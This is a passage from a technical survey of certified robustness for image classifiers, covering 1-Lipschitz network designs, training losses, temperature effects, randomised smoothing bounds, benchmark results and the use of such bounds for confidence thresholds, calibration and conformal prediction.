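Making a convolution filter's own matrix orthogonal does not make the whole layer orthogonal. Lai and colleagues use the Fourier transform, which turns a convolution that wraps around the picture's edges into a separate small matrix for each frequency. If all these matrices preserve length, so does the convolution. Such layers are easy to implement incorrectly. Boissin, Mamalet and colleagues (2026) present *Orthogonium*, a software library of these layers, and report that their tests exposed critical errors in existing implementations.

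### Activations and residual layers

Even with orthogonal weight matrices, the bound can be loose if the activation function between them discards too much of the gradient. In the small network, dividing both weight matrices by their spectral norm, √2, makes the layers 1-Lipschitz, but the logit of A becomes |w·x|/2, which has only half the maximum slope of a 1-Lipschitz function. According to Brau and colleagues, Anil and colleagues proved in 2019 that ReLU networks with such norm limits cannot represent the absolute value without losing gradient.

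MaxMin, which sorts units in pairs, solves this problem. With the rescaled first matrix, the hidden units receive w·x/√2 and −w·x/√2. MaxMin outputs |w·x|/√2 and −|w·x|/√2, and a last row of (1/√2, −1/√2) combines these into |w·x|. Both weight matrices have norm 1, and the logit is as steep as those norms allow.

The activation in *LipNeXt* takes the absolute value of a chosen fraction of the coordinates, three quarters by default, and leaves the others unchanged. The rotation computed above makes the first coordinate w·x, so following it with one absolute value reproduces the small network. MaxMin is the same operation with the fraction set to one half, apart from a rotation before and after it.

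A residual layer can also be 1-Lipschitz if its branch subtracts rather than adds:

f(x) = x − (2/‖W‖₂²) Wᵀ ReLU(Wx + b)

To see why, compare two inputs that differ by Δx. Let Δv be the resulting difference in Wx and Δu the difference in the ReLU outputs. Then

‖Δf‖₂² ≤ ‖Δx‖₂² − (4/‖W‖₂²) Σ Δu_i(Δv_i − Δu_i)

The slope constraint that LipSDP uses also makes each term of the sum non-negative, so the layer never increases the distance between two inputs. If W is the single row w and b is zero, the layer leaves inputs with w·x ≤ 0 unchanged and reflects the others across the hyperplane w·x = 0. The component of the output along w is then −|w·x|, so a final linear layer with row −w recovers the small network's logit.

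All three constructions compute the same function as the original network, so the true minimum is unchanged. But the product rule with the class difference gives a margin constant of 1 instead of 2. At radius 1, this raises the lower bound on the probability of A from 0.500 to 0.731, which equals the true minimum. At radius 3, the bound rises from 0.018 to 0.269.

Fazlyab and colleagues note that a deep stack of such residual layers can shrink distances too much, because a layer's true Lipschitz constant may be less than 1. They propose a version of the layer with an adjustable constant.

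### Staying on the orthogonal manifold

*LipNeXt* trains the orthogonal matrices directly. At each step, the optimiser computes the ordinary gradient G of the loss with respect to W and takes the skew-symmetric part of WᵀG,

S = (WᵀG − GᵀW)/2

This is the part of the gradient that points along the set of orthogonal matrices, which mathematicians call the orthogonal manifold. In its simplest form, with step size η, the update is

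W ← W exp(−ηS)

The exponential of a skew-symmetric matrix is orthogonal, and so is its product with W.

A short series is accurate here because each update is tiny, which is an advantage over the earlier exponential map. *LipNeXt* stops after the squared term when the update's Frobenius norm is below 0.05, and adds terms for larger updates. In two dimensions, stopping there stretches vectors by at most one part in five million. These errors still accumulate, so once per epoch the program replaces each matrix with the nearest orthogonal one. Without this reset, certified robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at radius 36/255 fell from 73.2% to 72.3%.

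The network also has to combine information from neighbouring pixels without increasing the distance between any two inputs. *LipNeXt* proves that a filter acting on one channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves length only if it has a single non-zero entry, equal to 1 or −1, so it can only shift the picture. The network therefore rotates the channels, shifts a quarter of them by one pixel in four directions, and rotates back. Removing the shifts lowered CIFAR-10 accuracy from 85.0% to 62.2%. Shifting every channel lowered it to 79.0%, perhaps because the network then loses information about absolute positions.

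### Losses that spend a limited margin

A 1-Lipschitz network cannot increase its margins by scaling up its weights, so the loss decides how it distributes them. The most direct choice subtracts an offset m from the correct class's logit before the softmax. If m = √2Lε, the cross-entropy becomes

log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−m_j(x) + √2Lε))

which is the worst-case loss with the Lipschitz bound put in. Prach and Lampert (2024), in *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification*, use an offset of 1/4 for a target radius of 36/255. For a 1-Lipschitz network, this offset corresponds to a slightly larger radius, 0.177 instead of 0.141.

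GloRo, published by Leino, Wang and Fredrikson in 2021, adds an extra class that means "not certified". Its logit is the highest rival logit plus √2Lε, and training applies ordinary cross-entropy to the original classes and the extra one together. The input is certified at radius ε exactly when the extra class does not win. For the small network with L = 1, the logits are 2 for A and 0 for B. At radius 1 the extra logit is 1.41, so A wins and the input is certified. At radius 2 it is 2.83, so the extra class wins and the input is not certified. A later loss, EMMA, which *LipNeXt* uses, adjusts the offset for each input according to its closest rival.

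Fazlyab and colleagues reward the certified radius itself. Let L_j be the Lipschitz constant of margin j. The smallest ratio m_j/L_j is a certified radius, and they replace it with the smooth lower bound

−(1/k) log Σ_{j≠y} exp(−k m_j/L_j)

where a larger k follows the smallest ratio more closely. If every L_j equals L and k = L, this expression is the log-odds divided by L. Raising it is then the same as increasing the distance over which the class probability provably stays above 1/2.

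An older loss subtracts a multiple of the smallest margin from the cross-entropy, which rewards larger margins without limit. Lai and colleagues argue that a network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every training input a large margin, so effort spent on inputs that already have one is wasted. Their logit annealing loss is

−T(1 − p_y)^β log p_y

where T is a temperature and p_y comes from a softmax with an offset. The factor (1 − p_y)^β removes most of the loss once p_y is high. With β = 2, for example, an input with p_y = 0.5 contributes about 160 times as much as one with p_y = 0.9, whereas under plain cross-entropy it contributes about 7 times as much.

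On CIFAR-100, the median certified radius was 0.258 with cross-entropy, 0.275 with the older margin reward and 0.284 with logit annealing. On ImageNet, changing only the loss raised certified accuracy from 35.3% to 36.6% at radius 36/255 and from 16.9% to 18.7% at 108/255. For a medium-sized CIFAR-10 network trained without extra data, certified accuracy rose from 68.9% to 69.7% at 36/255 but fell from 42.7% to 40.7% at 108/255.

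### Temperature

Dividing the logits by a temperature t divides the margins and the Lipschitz constant by the same number. The certified radius depends only on their ratio, so it stays the same, but the probability bound changes:

p_y ≥ 1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(−(m_j(x) − √2Lε)/t))

Take two classes, a margin of 0.5 and logits with L = 1. The certified radius is 0.354 at every temperature, but the probabilities differ greatly:

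| Temperature | Probability at x | Lower bound, radius 0.2 | Lower bound, radius 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.622 | 0.554 | 0.448 |
| 0.25 | 0.881 | 0.704 | 0.304 |
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.898 | 0.112 |

Lowering the temperature raises the bound inside the certified radius and lowers it outside. With two classes, adjusting the temperature can produce any bound between 0.5 and 1 at a radius of 0.2 without changing the network's predictions or robustness. A minimum probability of 0.898 therefore means little without the temperature and evidence that the resulting probabilities are calibrated.

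1-Lipschitz networks need a low temperature to produce confident probabilities. If the √2 formula gives a certified radius of 0.3, the smallest margin is only 0.42, so at t = 1 the class has a probability of at most 0.604. Prach and Lampert train their 1-Lipschitz networks at a temperature of 1/4, and even their ordinary network at 1/8. Applying a plain softmax to such a network gives different probabilities from those used in the training loss.

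Published certified accuracies can be converted to probability bounds if the temperature t is known. For example, if the √2 formula gives a ten-class network a certified radius of 108/255 at some image, then every margin is at least 0.599 at the image and at least 0.399 within a distance of 36/255. The lower bound on the class probability within that distance is 0.858 if t = 0.1, but only 0.142 if t = 1.

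### Certified accuracy on image benchmarks

The results in *LipNeXt* appear to be the highest published for deterministic L2 certification as of late 2026. The table compares them on CIFAR-10 with those of BRONet, Lai and colleagues' network. Some of the networks were also trained on images generated by a diffusion model.

| Network (parameters) | Generated images | Accuracy | 36/255 | 72/255 | 108/255 |
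|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRONet (68 million) | no | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt (64 million) | no | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt (256 million) | no | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |
| BRONet (68 million) | yes | 87.2% | 78.3% | 67.4% | 54.5% |
| LipNeXt (256 million) | yes | 88.2% | 79.2% | 68.0% | 54.9% |
| LipNeXt (512 million) | yes | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |

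The generated images account for much of the progress. They raised the certified accuracy of the 256-million-parameter network at 108/255 by 11.6 percentage points. They also add information from outside CIFAR-10. Prach and Lampert note that one widely used set was filtered with a model trained on 940 million images, so these results don't show what certified accuracy is achievable with CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images alone.

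On ImageNet, a LipNeXt network with two billion parameters reached 41.2% certified accuracy at radius 36/255 and 57.0% ordinary accuracy. *LipNeXt* trained a separate network for each test radius, using that radius in training. The network for radius 1 reached 22.4% certified and 41.0% ordinary accuracy, whereas an earlier Lipschitz network had reached 14.2% certified accuracy at that radius. At 36/255, the improvement over BRONet was only 0.5 percentage points. BRONet had reached 40.7% with 86 million parameters and generated images, which the LipNeXt networks did not use here.

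Small differences between such results may be noise. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, the sampling error of a certified accuracy near 80% is about 0.4 percentage points. Training adds more variation, since it starts from random weights and shuffles the data. For *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds*, Le and Cao (2026) trained ten small networks on MNIST that differed only in the random seed. The networks' accuracies had a standard deviation of 0.057 percentage points, but the share of 100 test images that α,β-CROWN could certify at L∞ radius 0.007 had a standard deviation of 28.9 percentage points. Le and Cao also found no confidence intervals in eleven papers on certified robustness, including *LipNeXt* and the paper by Lai and colleagues.

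The 28.9-point spread probably overstates the problem for 1-Lipschitz networks. Le and Cao trained ordinary networks and tested them at radii where the certified share falls steeply, from an average of 81.6% at 0.006 to 22.3% at 0.008. At that rate, the spread corresponds to a difference of only about 0.001 in the radius, or about a seventh of the radius. Certified accuracy falls far more slowly with the radius in the table above. *LipNeXt* also reports steady gains of about two points with each increase in width on an ImageNet subset, which would be unlikely if results varied by many points between seeds. But nobody has checked this by training the leading networks with several seeds.

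### Does a small Lipschitz constant cost accuracy?

Huster and colleagues argued in 2018 that the usual ways of bounding Lipschitz constants restrict what a network can represent. Their standard example is the absolute value, and the rescaled ReLU version of the small network has this weakness. Their argument holds for plain ReLU layers with norm limits, but not for every 1-Lipschitz network.

Béthune and colleagues replied in 2022 that a Lipschitz limit does not by itself rule out any classifier that an ordinary network can represent. If a network has Lipschitz constant L, dividing its logits by L gives a 1-Lipschitz network with the same predictions and therefore the same accuracy, though its certified radii may be tiny.

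The remaining question is whether 1-Lipschitz layers can express these functions. Anil and colleagues proved that networks with sorting activations and suitable norm limits can approximate any Lipschitz function, but their theorem uses L∞ norms and doesn't carry over directly to L2. Murari and colleagues proved in 2025 that 1-Lipschitz residual networks with ReLUs can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function on a bounded, closed set. According to Brau and colleagues, both theorems cover only functions with a single output. That is enough for the margin between two classes, but the problem is still open for networks with many logits.

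Prach and Lampert designed one architecture from 1-Lipschitz layers and changed only a setting in the loss. With one value, the network reached 93.2% accuracy on CIFAR-10 but certified no inputs at radius 36/255. With another, it reached 76.8% accuracy and 61.7% certified accuracy. No value they tried made it both highly accurate and highly robust.

They also trained 1-Lipschitz networks for 3,000 epochs without varying the images, and one network certified almost all the training images at radius 1. The same networks did much worse on test images. At least for a dataset as small as CIFAR-10, the training result conflicts with Lai and colleagues' explanation for their loss function, that the networks lack the capacity for large margins on most training data.

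Prach and Lampert instead blame a shortage of data, and construct a case where this is provably the cause. Each input has d − 1 coordinates equal to 1 or −1, and the label is an arbitrary function of them. The last coordinate also encodes the label, but its size δ is tiny. An ordinary classifier reads the last coordinate and is always right. A perturbation of size δ can erase that coordinate, so a robust classifier has to learn the arbitrary function, which requires exponentially many examples in d. With 50,000 examples, 23 coordinates are enough to keep the average robust accuracy of any learning method below 51%, although a perfectly robust classifier exists. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) had earlier proved a smaller gap in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, which also holds for every training algorithm and type of model.

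CIFAR-10 has some of the same structure. Prach and Lampert removed the 512 directions in which the photographs vary most, which left about 2% of the variance. An ordinary network still classified 85% of the test photographs correctly from what remained, but a 1-Lipschitz network certified only 9% of its own training photographs against perturbations of size 36/255. Much of the information that ordinary classifiers use is faint enough for a perturbation of that size to erase.

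Each doubling of the number of training photographs added about 5 percentage points of certified accuracy. Longer training on the same data helped much less. At 5 points per doubling, going from 62% to 82% takes 16 times as much data, and the gain per doubling must shrink as accuracy approaches 100%.

The results in *LipNeXt* fit this explanation on small datasets but not on large ones. On CIFAR-10, enlarging the network beyond a certain size lowered certified accuracy until generated images were added. Capacity does seem to be a limit on a 400-class subset of ImageNet, which has far more photographs. Widening the network there from 1,024 to 4,096 channels raised certified accuracy at radius 1 from 22.9% to 30.0%.

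The loss of accuracy is largest for transformers. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds* (Newhouse, Hess and Cesista, 2025) describes a language model with 145 million parameters and a Lipschitz bound below 10. It predicted 21% of the tokens in internet text correctly, compared with 39.4% for an ordinary model of the same kind. Matching the ordinary model's accuracy raised the bound to 10²⁶⁴. The true Lipschitz constant may be far smaller, but a bound that large gives no useful lower bound on a probability.

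## Bounds for predictions averaged over random noise

Randomised smoothing gives useful bounds for networks of any size and design, including transformers with no finite Lipschitz constant. It does so by changing the function. Instead of the network's class probability at an input, one uses the average of that probability over copies of the input with random noise added:

p̄_y(x) = E[p_y(x + δ)]

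Here δ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every coordinate. The average p̄_y varies slowly even where p_y changes abruptly, because the noisy copies of two nearby inputs cover almost the same region. The bounds below are all on the minimum of p̄_y over the L2 ball and do not limit how far p_y itself can fall.

In the standard version, which Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter published in 2019, each noisy copy counts as one vote for the class the network predicts, and p̄_y is class y's share of the votes. The theory applies to both votes and softmax outputs because it only requires values between 0 and 1.

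### The inverse-normal Lipschitz constant

Let Φ be the distribution function of a standard normal variable. For example, Φ(1.28) ≈ 0.9, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28. For any network, Φ⁻¹(p̄_y(x)) has Lipschitz constant 1/σ as a function of x. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) proves this for σ = 1 by bounding a gradient, and *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning* (2019) states it for every σ.

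The proof finds the steepest slope that p̄_y can have at an input where its value is known. If X is a vector of independent standard normal variables, the slope in the direction of a unit vector u is

u·∇p̄_y(x) = (1/σ) E[p_y(x + σX) (X·u)]

High values of p_y add most to this slope where X·u is large. Moving some of p_y's value from where X·u is low to where X·u is higher and p_y is below 1 can therefore make the slope steeper while keeping the average fixed. The slope is steepest when p_y equals 1 on the half-space where X·u ≥ −Φ⁻¹(p̄_y) and 0 elsewhere. It is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄_y))/σ. The derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p̄_y is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄_y)), so by the chain rule the slope of Φ⁻¹(p̄_y) in this case is 1/σ.

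It follows that for every x′ in the ball of radius ε

p̄_y(x′) ≥ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p̄_y(x)) − ε/σ)

Kumar and colleagues prove the same bound without derivatives, using the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistics. The ratio between the noise densities around x′ and around x depends only on the position along the line from x to x′, so the worst function is again a half-space whose boundary is perpendicular to that line.

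With an averaged probability of 0.9 and σ = ε = 0.5, the lower bound is Φ(1.282 − 1) = 0.611. Applying a Lipschitz constant directly to p̄_y gives a weaker bound, as it did for the softmax. The standard normal density φ never exceeds 0.399, so p̄_y has Lipschitz constant 0.399/σ and the bound is 0.9 − 0.399 = 0.501. The simpler constant that Salman and colleagues derive first is twice as large and gives a bound of 0.102.

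To keep the averaged probability at or above a level τ, one solves for the distance:

ε = σ(Φ⁻¹(p̄_y(x)) − Φ⁻¹(τ))

For p̄_y = 0.9 and σ = 0.5, this distance is 0.641 when τ = 0.5 and 0.220 when τ = 0.8. At τ = 0.5, it is the certified radius of Cohen and colleagues. *Multi-scale Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2023) uses higher values of τ for classifiers that decline to answer when the averaged probability is too low. The distance grows in proportion to σ if p̄_y stays the same, but stronger noise hides more of the image and usually lowers p̄_y.

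The label can be safe even when its averaged probability is below 1/2. If the runner-up has averaged probability p̄_j, the certified radius is (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p̄_y) − Φ⁻¹(p̄_j)), which is 0.257 for probabilities of 0.4 and 0.1 with σ = 0.5. In *Certified Robustness for Top-k Predictions against Adversarial Perturbations via Randomized Smoothing*, Jia, Cao and colleagues (2019) extend this result to guarantee that a label stays among the k most likely. They also prove that no larger radius can be certified without further assumptions about the network.

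### Sampling error

Nobody can compute the average exactly for a large network, so a program estimates it from random samples and subtracts an allowance for error. For n samples and a failure probability α, Hoeffding's inequality gives an allowance of √(ln(1/α)/(2n)). With 10,000 samples and α = 0.001, this is 0.0186, so an observed average of 0.9 gives p̄_y ≥ 0.881, which reduces the lower bound over the ball from 0.611 to 0.572.

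Tighter confidence bounds recover part of the loss. For votes, the Clopper–Pearson interval uses the exact binomial distribution. With 9,000 votes out of 10,000, it gives a lower limit of about 0.890 and a bound of 0.590. For softmax outputs, *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing* (Delattre, Araujo and colleagues, 2023) uses the empirical Bernstein inequality, whose allowance shrinks with the variance of the sampled scores. If that variance is 0.01, the allowance falls to 0.0057 and the bound rises to 0.599. A small Lipschitz constant L also helps here, because the variance is at most σ²L².

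Sampling also limits the certified radius. If the network assigns all of 100,000 noisy copies to the same class, we only know that the averaged probability of that class is at least 0.99993. With σ = 0.25, the certified radius can then be at most about 0.95, and Kumar and colleagues found that many ImageNet images had exactly this radius. Doubling it at the same σ would take more than 10¹⁴ samples.

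The runner-up formula needs several estimates to hold at once. The safe approach is to divide α by the number of classes, but this widens the confidence intervals when there are 1,000 classes. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, point out that earlier work had divided α by 2, as if only the top two classes mattered, and give a counterexample to that approach. Their method uses a first batch of samples to merge the unlikely classes into groups, which typically leaves three to five intervals.

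### Using the whole distribution of scores

The worst-case function scores 1 on one side of a hyperplane and 0 on the other. A network that gives all the noisy copies similar scores is clearly not this function, but we can't tell that from the average score alone. Kumar and colleagues give the extreme example of a network that assigns 0.55 to every noisy copy.

Their remedy is to bound the scores level by level. Choose levels 0 = s₀ < s₁ < … < s_n, and let P_j be a lower bound on the probability that a noisy copy scores at least s_j. Whether a copy reaches a given level is a yes-or-no outcome, so the half-space bound applies to each level separately, and the sum is

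p̄_y(x′) ≥ Σ_j (s_j − s_{j−1}) Φ(Φ⁻¹(P_j) − ε/σ)

Suppose half the noisy copies score 0.8 and half score 1, so the average is again 0.9. Every copy scores at least 0.8, and with σ = ε = 0.5 the bound is 0.8 + 0.2 × Φ(−1) = 0.832 instead of 0.611.

Sampling error removes much of this gain. Kumar and colleagues use the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which allows the same error at every level, 0.0195 for 10,000 samples. This lowers the bound to 0.715, still well above 0.572. Most of the loss comes from allowing for the possibility that 2% of the copies score below 0.8, although none of the samples did. Separate binomial intervals for the two levels, each with half the failure probability, are much narrower for proportions near 1 and give a bound of 0.818, but they require the levels to be fixed before sampling.

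For the constant score of 0.55, the theoretical distance is infinite. But with 100,000 samples, σ = 0.25 and α = 0.001, the method guarantees an average above 0.5 up to a distance of 0.29, about ten times the distance guaranteed using the average alone.

Kumar and colleagues tested the method on the networks that Cohen and colleagues had trained for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with 100,000 samples per image. They counted the images whose averaged score provably stays above various thresholds. At a radius of 0.25, using the distribution of scores certified clearly more images than using only their average. On CIFAR-10, it still certified more in most cases when they made no allowance for sampling error in the simpler method's average, so the improvement doesn't come from a loose estimate of that average.

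They also compared the certified radius computed from votes with the network's softmax score and found very little correlation. On ImageNet, many images had a large radius but a low score.

### Adding a Lipschitz constant of the original network

A half-space also has a sudden jump, which a network with a known Lipschitz constant cannot have. If p_y has constant L, the 2023 paper by Delattre and colleagues shows that p̄_y has constant at most

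L · erf(1/(2√2 Lσ))

where erf is the error function. This is never larger than L or than 0.399/σ, the constant from averaging alone. The gain is greatest when those two are equal. The new constant is then 21% smaller than either, and a certified radius computed from it is 26% larger.

One test applied a related formula for the whole score vector to a CIFAR-10 network with a Lipschitz constant of 5, using 10,000 samples. At radius 0.25, the network's own constant certified 27.2% of the images, averaging alone 28.2%, and the combination 39.1%. At radius 0.5, the shares were 9.2%, 0% and 13.5%. The figures for averaging alone understate what it can certify, because they use the direct constant rather than the inverse-normal one.

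The 2025 paper by Delattre and colleagues tightens the inverse-normal bound. Among functions with values between 0 and 1 that never change faster than L, a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 over a distance of 1/L has the steepest average. The lower bound on the minimum comes from finding the position where the ramp's average equals p̄_y(x), moving down the ramp by ε, and computing the average there. With L = 4, σ = 0.12 and an averaged probability of 0.9, the radius within which the average provably stays above 0.5 grows from 0.154 to 0.180.

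The difficulty is finding a valid L. For an ordinary ResNet-110, a gradient search estimated the local constant at 235, while the product of the layers' constants was 23 billion. Training with noise of standard deviation 1 lowered the estimate to 3.8, but the product was 130 billion. For LiResNet, a network designed for a small constant and trained with noise of standard deviation 0.5, the estimate was 4.8 and the product was 6. With the valid constant of 6, the distance in the example is 0.166, an 8% improvement.

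The paper's experiment with the new radius used estimated constants and evaluated the formula only at the centre of the ball. The resulting accuracies were closer to the accuracies under attack, which suggests that smoothness explains part of the gap. Delattre and colleagues state that these accuracies are approximations, not guarantees.

### The small network after smoothing

In the small example network, p_A depends only on w·x, so the average is an integral over a single normal variable. With σ = 1, averaging lowers the probability of A at x from 0.881 to 0.849. The table gives lower bounds on the averaged probability, without sampling error. The ramp uses L = 1/4, the Lipschitz constant of p_A.

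| | Radius 1 | Radius 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Average alone | 0.512 | 0.024 |
| Average and ramp | 0.650 | 0.199 |
| Whole distribution | 0.724 | 0.528 |
| True minimum of the averaged probability | 0.735 | 0.675 |
| True minimum of the original probability | 0.731 | 0.500 |

At radius 3, the bound of 0.528 holds for the averaged network but not for the original one, which gives A a probability of 0.5 at the fold. The averaged probability stays above 0.5 because most noisy copies of an input on the fold lie away from it, where A's probability is higher. The bound therefore doesn't apply if a user certifies the averaged network but then runs the original network once per input.

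The system in use must therefore sample too, so its output at a perturbed input is another estimate. If p̄_y is at least 0.572 throughout the ball, an estimate from 10,000 fresh samples will be at least 0.554, except with probability at most 0.001. A clinic that compares this estimate with a cut-off has to allow for sampling error in both the bound and the new estimate.

### Cost and results

A 1-Lipschitz network gives a bound that holds with certainty after one forward pass. In the CIFAR-10 experiment with the 5-Lipschitz network, this pass took 0.004 seconds per picture, compared with 0.9 seconds for smoothing with 10,000 samples. According to *RRISE* (2026), certifying all 50,000 ImageNet test pictures with 100,000 samples each takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours, or nearly two minutes per picture. *RRISE* trains a second network to predict the averaged probabilities, then calibrates that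 network's predictions once to obtain radii that hold with high probability.

The failure probability α applies to each picture separately, so at α = 0.001, up to 50 of 50,000 certificates could be wrong on average. More samples allow a very small α with little loss of tightness, because the allowance in Hoeffding's inequality grows only with the square root of log(1/α).

Smoothing takes more computation but reaches much larger radii on ImageNet. Its early results relied on training the network for noisy inputs. Salman and colleagues trained on attacks against the averaged classifier and raised certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56%. These attacks must lower the average probability over many noisy copies of the input. Cohen and colleagues had tried raising the average loss instead, but this was ineffective.

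Since 2022, the leading approach has been to remove the noise before classifying. Carlini and colleagues pass each noisy picture through a diffusion model, a network trained to predict the noise in a picture, subtract the predicted noise in one step, and give the result to a pre-trained classifier. The certificate remains valid because the denoiser and the classifier together are just another function with outputs between 0 and 1. Delattre and colleagues measured certified accuracy on ImageNet for this method, and for a variant that also tunes how logits become scores, with 10,000 samples and the best of three noise levels at each radius:

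| Radius | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denoise, then vote | 79.9% | 69.6% | 51.6% | 36.0% | 25.5% | 14.0% |
| With tuned scores | 80.7% | 69.8% | 53.9% | 36.0% | 27.4% | 14.3% |

Each picture took 6.5 to 7 seconds. At radius 1, even the untuned method certified more than twice the 22.4% that *LipNeXt* reached with a deterministic guarantee. The two approaches are closer on CIFAR-10, where denoised smoothing reached 74.4% at radius 0.25 and the largest LipNeXt network reached 68.6% at 0.28. The difference on ImageNet isn't due to the certificates alone, because the pre-trained classifiers and diffusion models bring in information that the deterministic networks did not have.

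The tuned variant is a poor choice for anyone who needs a probability. It picks a separate temperature for each picture to maximize the certified radius, so scores for different pictures are not on the same scale. The certificate also assumes the temperature chosen at x, but the procedure might choose a different one at a perturbed input.

More recent work improves the denoising step. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues observe in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) that the denoised picture equals the original plus σ times the error in the predicted noise, so the classifier receives pictures unlike those it was trained on. They train the classifier on noise chosen to make this error as harmful as possible, and report the highest certified accuracies so far on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) guides the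 denoising over several steps, and one version outperformed the single-step method on ImageNet at noise levels of 1.5 and 2.

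## Using the bound for confidence thresholds, calibration and prediction sets

Suppose a system acts on its own when the chosen class has a probability of at least 0.8, and otherwise refers the case to a person. In the small example network, class A has probability 0.881 at x, so the system acts. The margin stays at 1 or more throughout the ball of radius 1, which certifies the label. But the probability can fall to 0.731 in that ball, so a perturbation can make the system refer a case it would otherwise have decided. The label is certified up to a distance of 2, but the probability is guaranteed to stay at or above 0.8 only up to a distance of 2 − log(0.8/0.2) = 0.614.

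An attacker may also want the system to act on a case that it should hand over. Ruling this out takes an upper bound on the probability, which comes from the same algebra with the sign reversed. With two classes and a margin constant of L,

p_y(x′) ≤ sigmoid(m(x) + Lε)

If the small network gives class A a margin of 1.1 at some input, A's probability there is 0.750, so the case goes to a person. Within an L2 distance of 0.5 from that input, the upper bound on A's probability is 0.832, and a perturbation of size 0.5 reaches it.

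Someone may already have perturbed the input a system receives. If the perturbation has length at most ε, the original lies in the ball of radius ε around the received input, so a bound over that ball also holds for the original. The system can therefore be set to act only when the lower bound, rather than the probability itself, is at least 0.8. With ε = 0.5, it still acts at x, where the lower bound is 0.818, and the original input must also have had a probability of at least 0.8. The drawback is that a person must now also handle every case with a probability between 0.8 and 0.868.

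None of these bounds shows that the label is right. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that even an already attacked input can have a certificate. As an extreme case, they describe a classifier that returns the same class with a score of 0.75 for every input, which passes every robustness test but is useless. Connecting a bound to correctness requires labelled data, which certified calibration and conformal prediction both use.

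### Calibration under attack

Operators who rely on confidence scores often monitor calibration and may withdraw a system when the figures look abnormal. Emde and colleagues note that an attacker could exploit this to force a withdrawal. They bound the damage with the Brier score, the mean squared difference between confidence and correctness. Let z_n be the highest class probability for input n, and let c_n be 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The score is

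(1/N) Σ (c_n − z_n)²

and lower is better. Now suppose that no perturbation within the radius can change the predicted label, and that z_n always stays between l_n and u_n. The correctness c_n is then fixed, so the attacker can only move the confidences. The worst confidence for a correct prediction is the lowest one allowed, and for a wrong prediction it is the highest. The largest possible score is therefore

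(1/N) [ Σ over correct predictions of (1 − l_n)² + Σ over wrong predictions of u_n² ]

For example, with three inputs:

| Prediction | Confidence | Proved range | Squared error | Worst squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.95 | 0.80 to 0.99 | 0.003 | 0.040 |
| Correct | 0.70 | 0.55 to 0.85 | 0.090 | 0.203 |
| Wrong | 0.60 | 0.45 to 0.75 | 0.360 | 0.563 |
| Mean | | | 0.151 | 0.268 |

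If we had only the lower bounds, and not the upper bound of 0.75, we would have to assume a confidence of 1 for the wrong prediction, and the worst score would rise to 0.414.

The formula is exact for the given ranges, but loose ranges make it pessimistic. Certifying the calibration error is harder. The usual estimate sorts predictions into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each by the number of predictions in its bin. Errors in opposite directions cancel within a bin, so the confidences that maximise the Brier score may not maximise the calibration error.

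For example, with three equal bins, the three inputs' worst Brier confidences of 0.80, 0.55 and 0.75 give a calibration error of 0.333. The first and third inputs share the top bin, where the underconfident correct prediction partly offsets the overconfident wrong one. Raising the first confidence to 0.99 improves the Brier score but removes most of this offset, which raises the calibration error to 0.397.

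Emde and colleagues write the search for the worst case as a mixed-integer programme, in which binary variables assign each prediction to a bin. They solve it with an iterative method that takes less than two minutes for 7,000 predictions and 15 bins. The method finds errors up to about 0.2 larger than those found by gradient ascent. But it may miss the maximum, so unlike the Brier formula, it does not give a proven upper limit on the calibration error.

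Their ranges come from randomised smoothing. At radius 0.25, the worst-case Brier score was about double the original score for networks smoothed with little noise, and less than 1.5 times the original for those smoothed with more. The noisier networks did worse at small radii. Emde and colleagues also fine-tuned CIFAR-10 networks on attacks that aim to raise the calibration error. The table compares them with networks trained on ordinary attacks, choosing among networks within three percentage points of the best certified accuracy for each method:

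| Radius | Certified accuracy | Worst Brier score, ordinary attacks | Calibration attacks | Calibration error found, ordinary attacks | Calibration attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 83–86% | 0.087 | 0.088 | 10.9% | 10.1% |
| 0.20 | 74–78% | 0.109 | 0.107 | 27.8% | 27.2% |
| 0.50 | 56–59% | 0.289 | 0.209 | 49.3% | 42.2% |
| 1.00 | 35–38% | 0.363 | 0.249 | 56.4% | 47.1% |

The new training helps mainly at the larger radii, where the worst case is still poor. On ImageNet the gain was only 1% to 2%. Choosing from 16 fine-tuned versions of each starting network favours the new method, although further fine-tuning on ordinary attacks did not achieve the same calibration. The figures also exclude every input for which smoothing could not certify the label at the given radius. A user needs a separate rule for those inputs, such as sending them to a person.

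### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of labels and guarantees that the set contains the true label with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It works with any classifier. One first sets aside n labelled inputs that played no part in training, known as the calibration set. For each of them, one computes a score that is high when the network considers the true label unlikely, for example

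s(x, y) = 1 − p_y(x)

If α is the permitted error rate, one sorts these scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q. The prediction set for a new input contains every label whose score is at most q.

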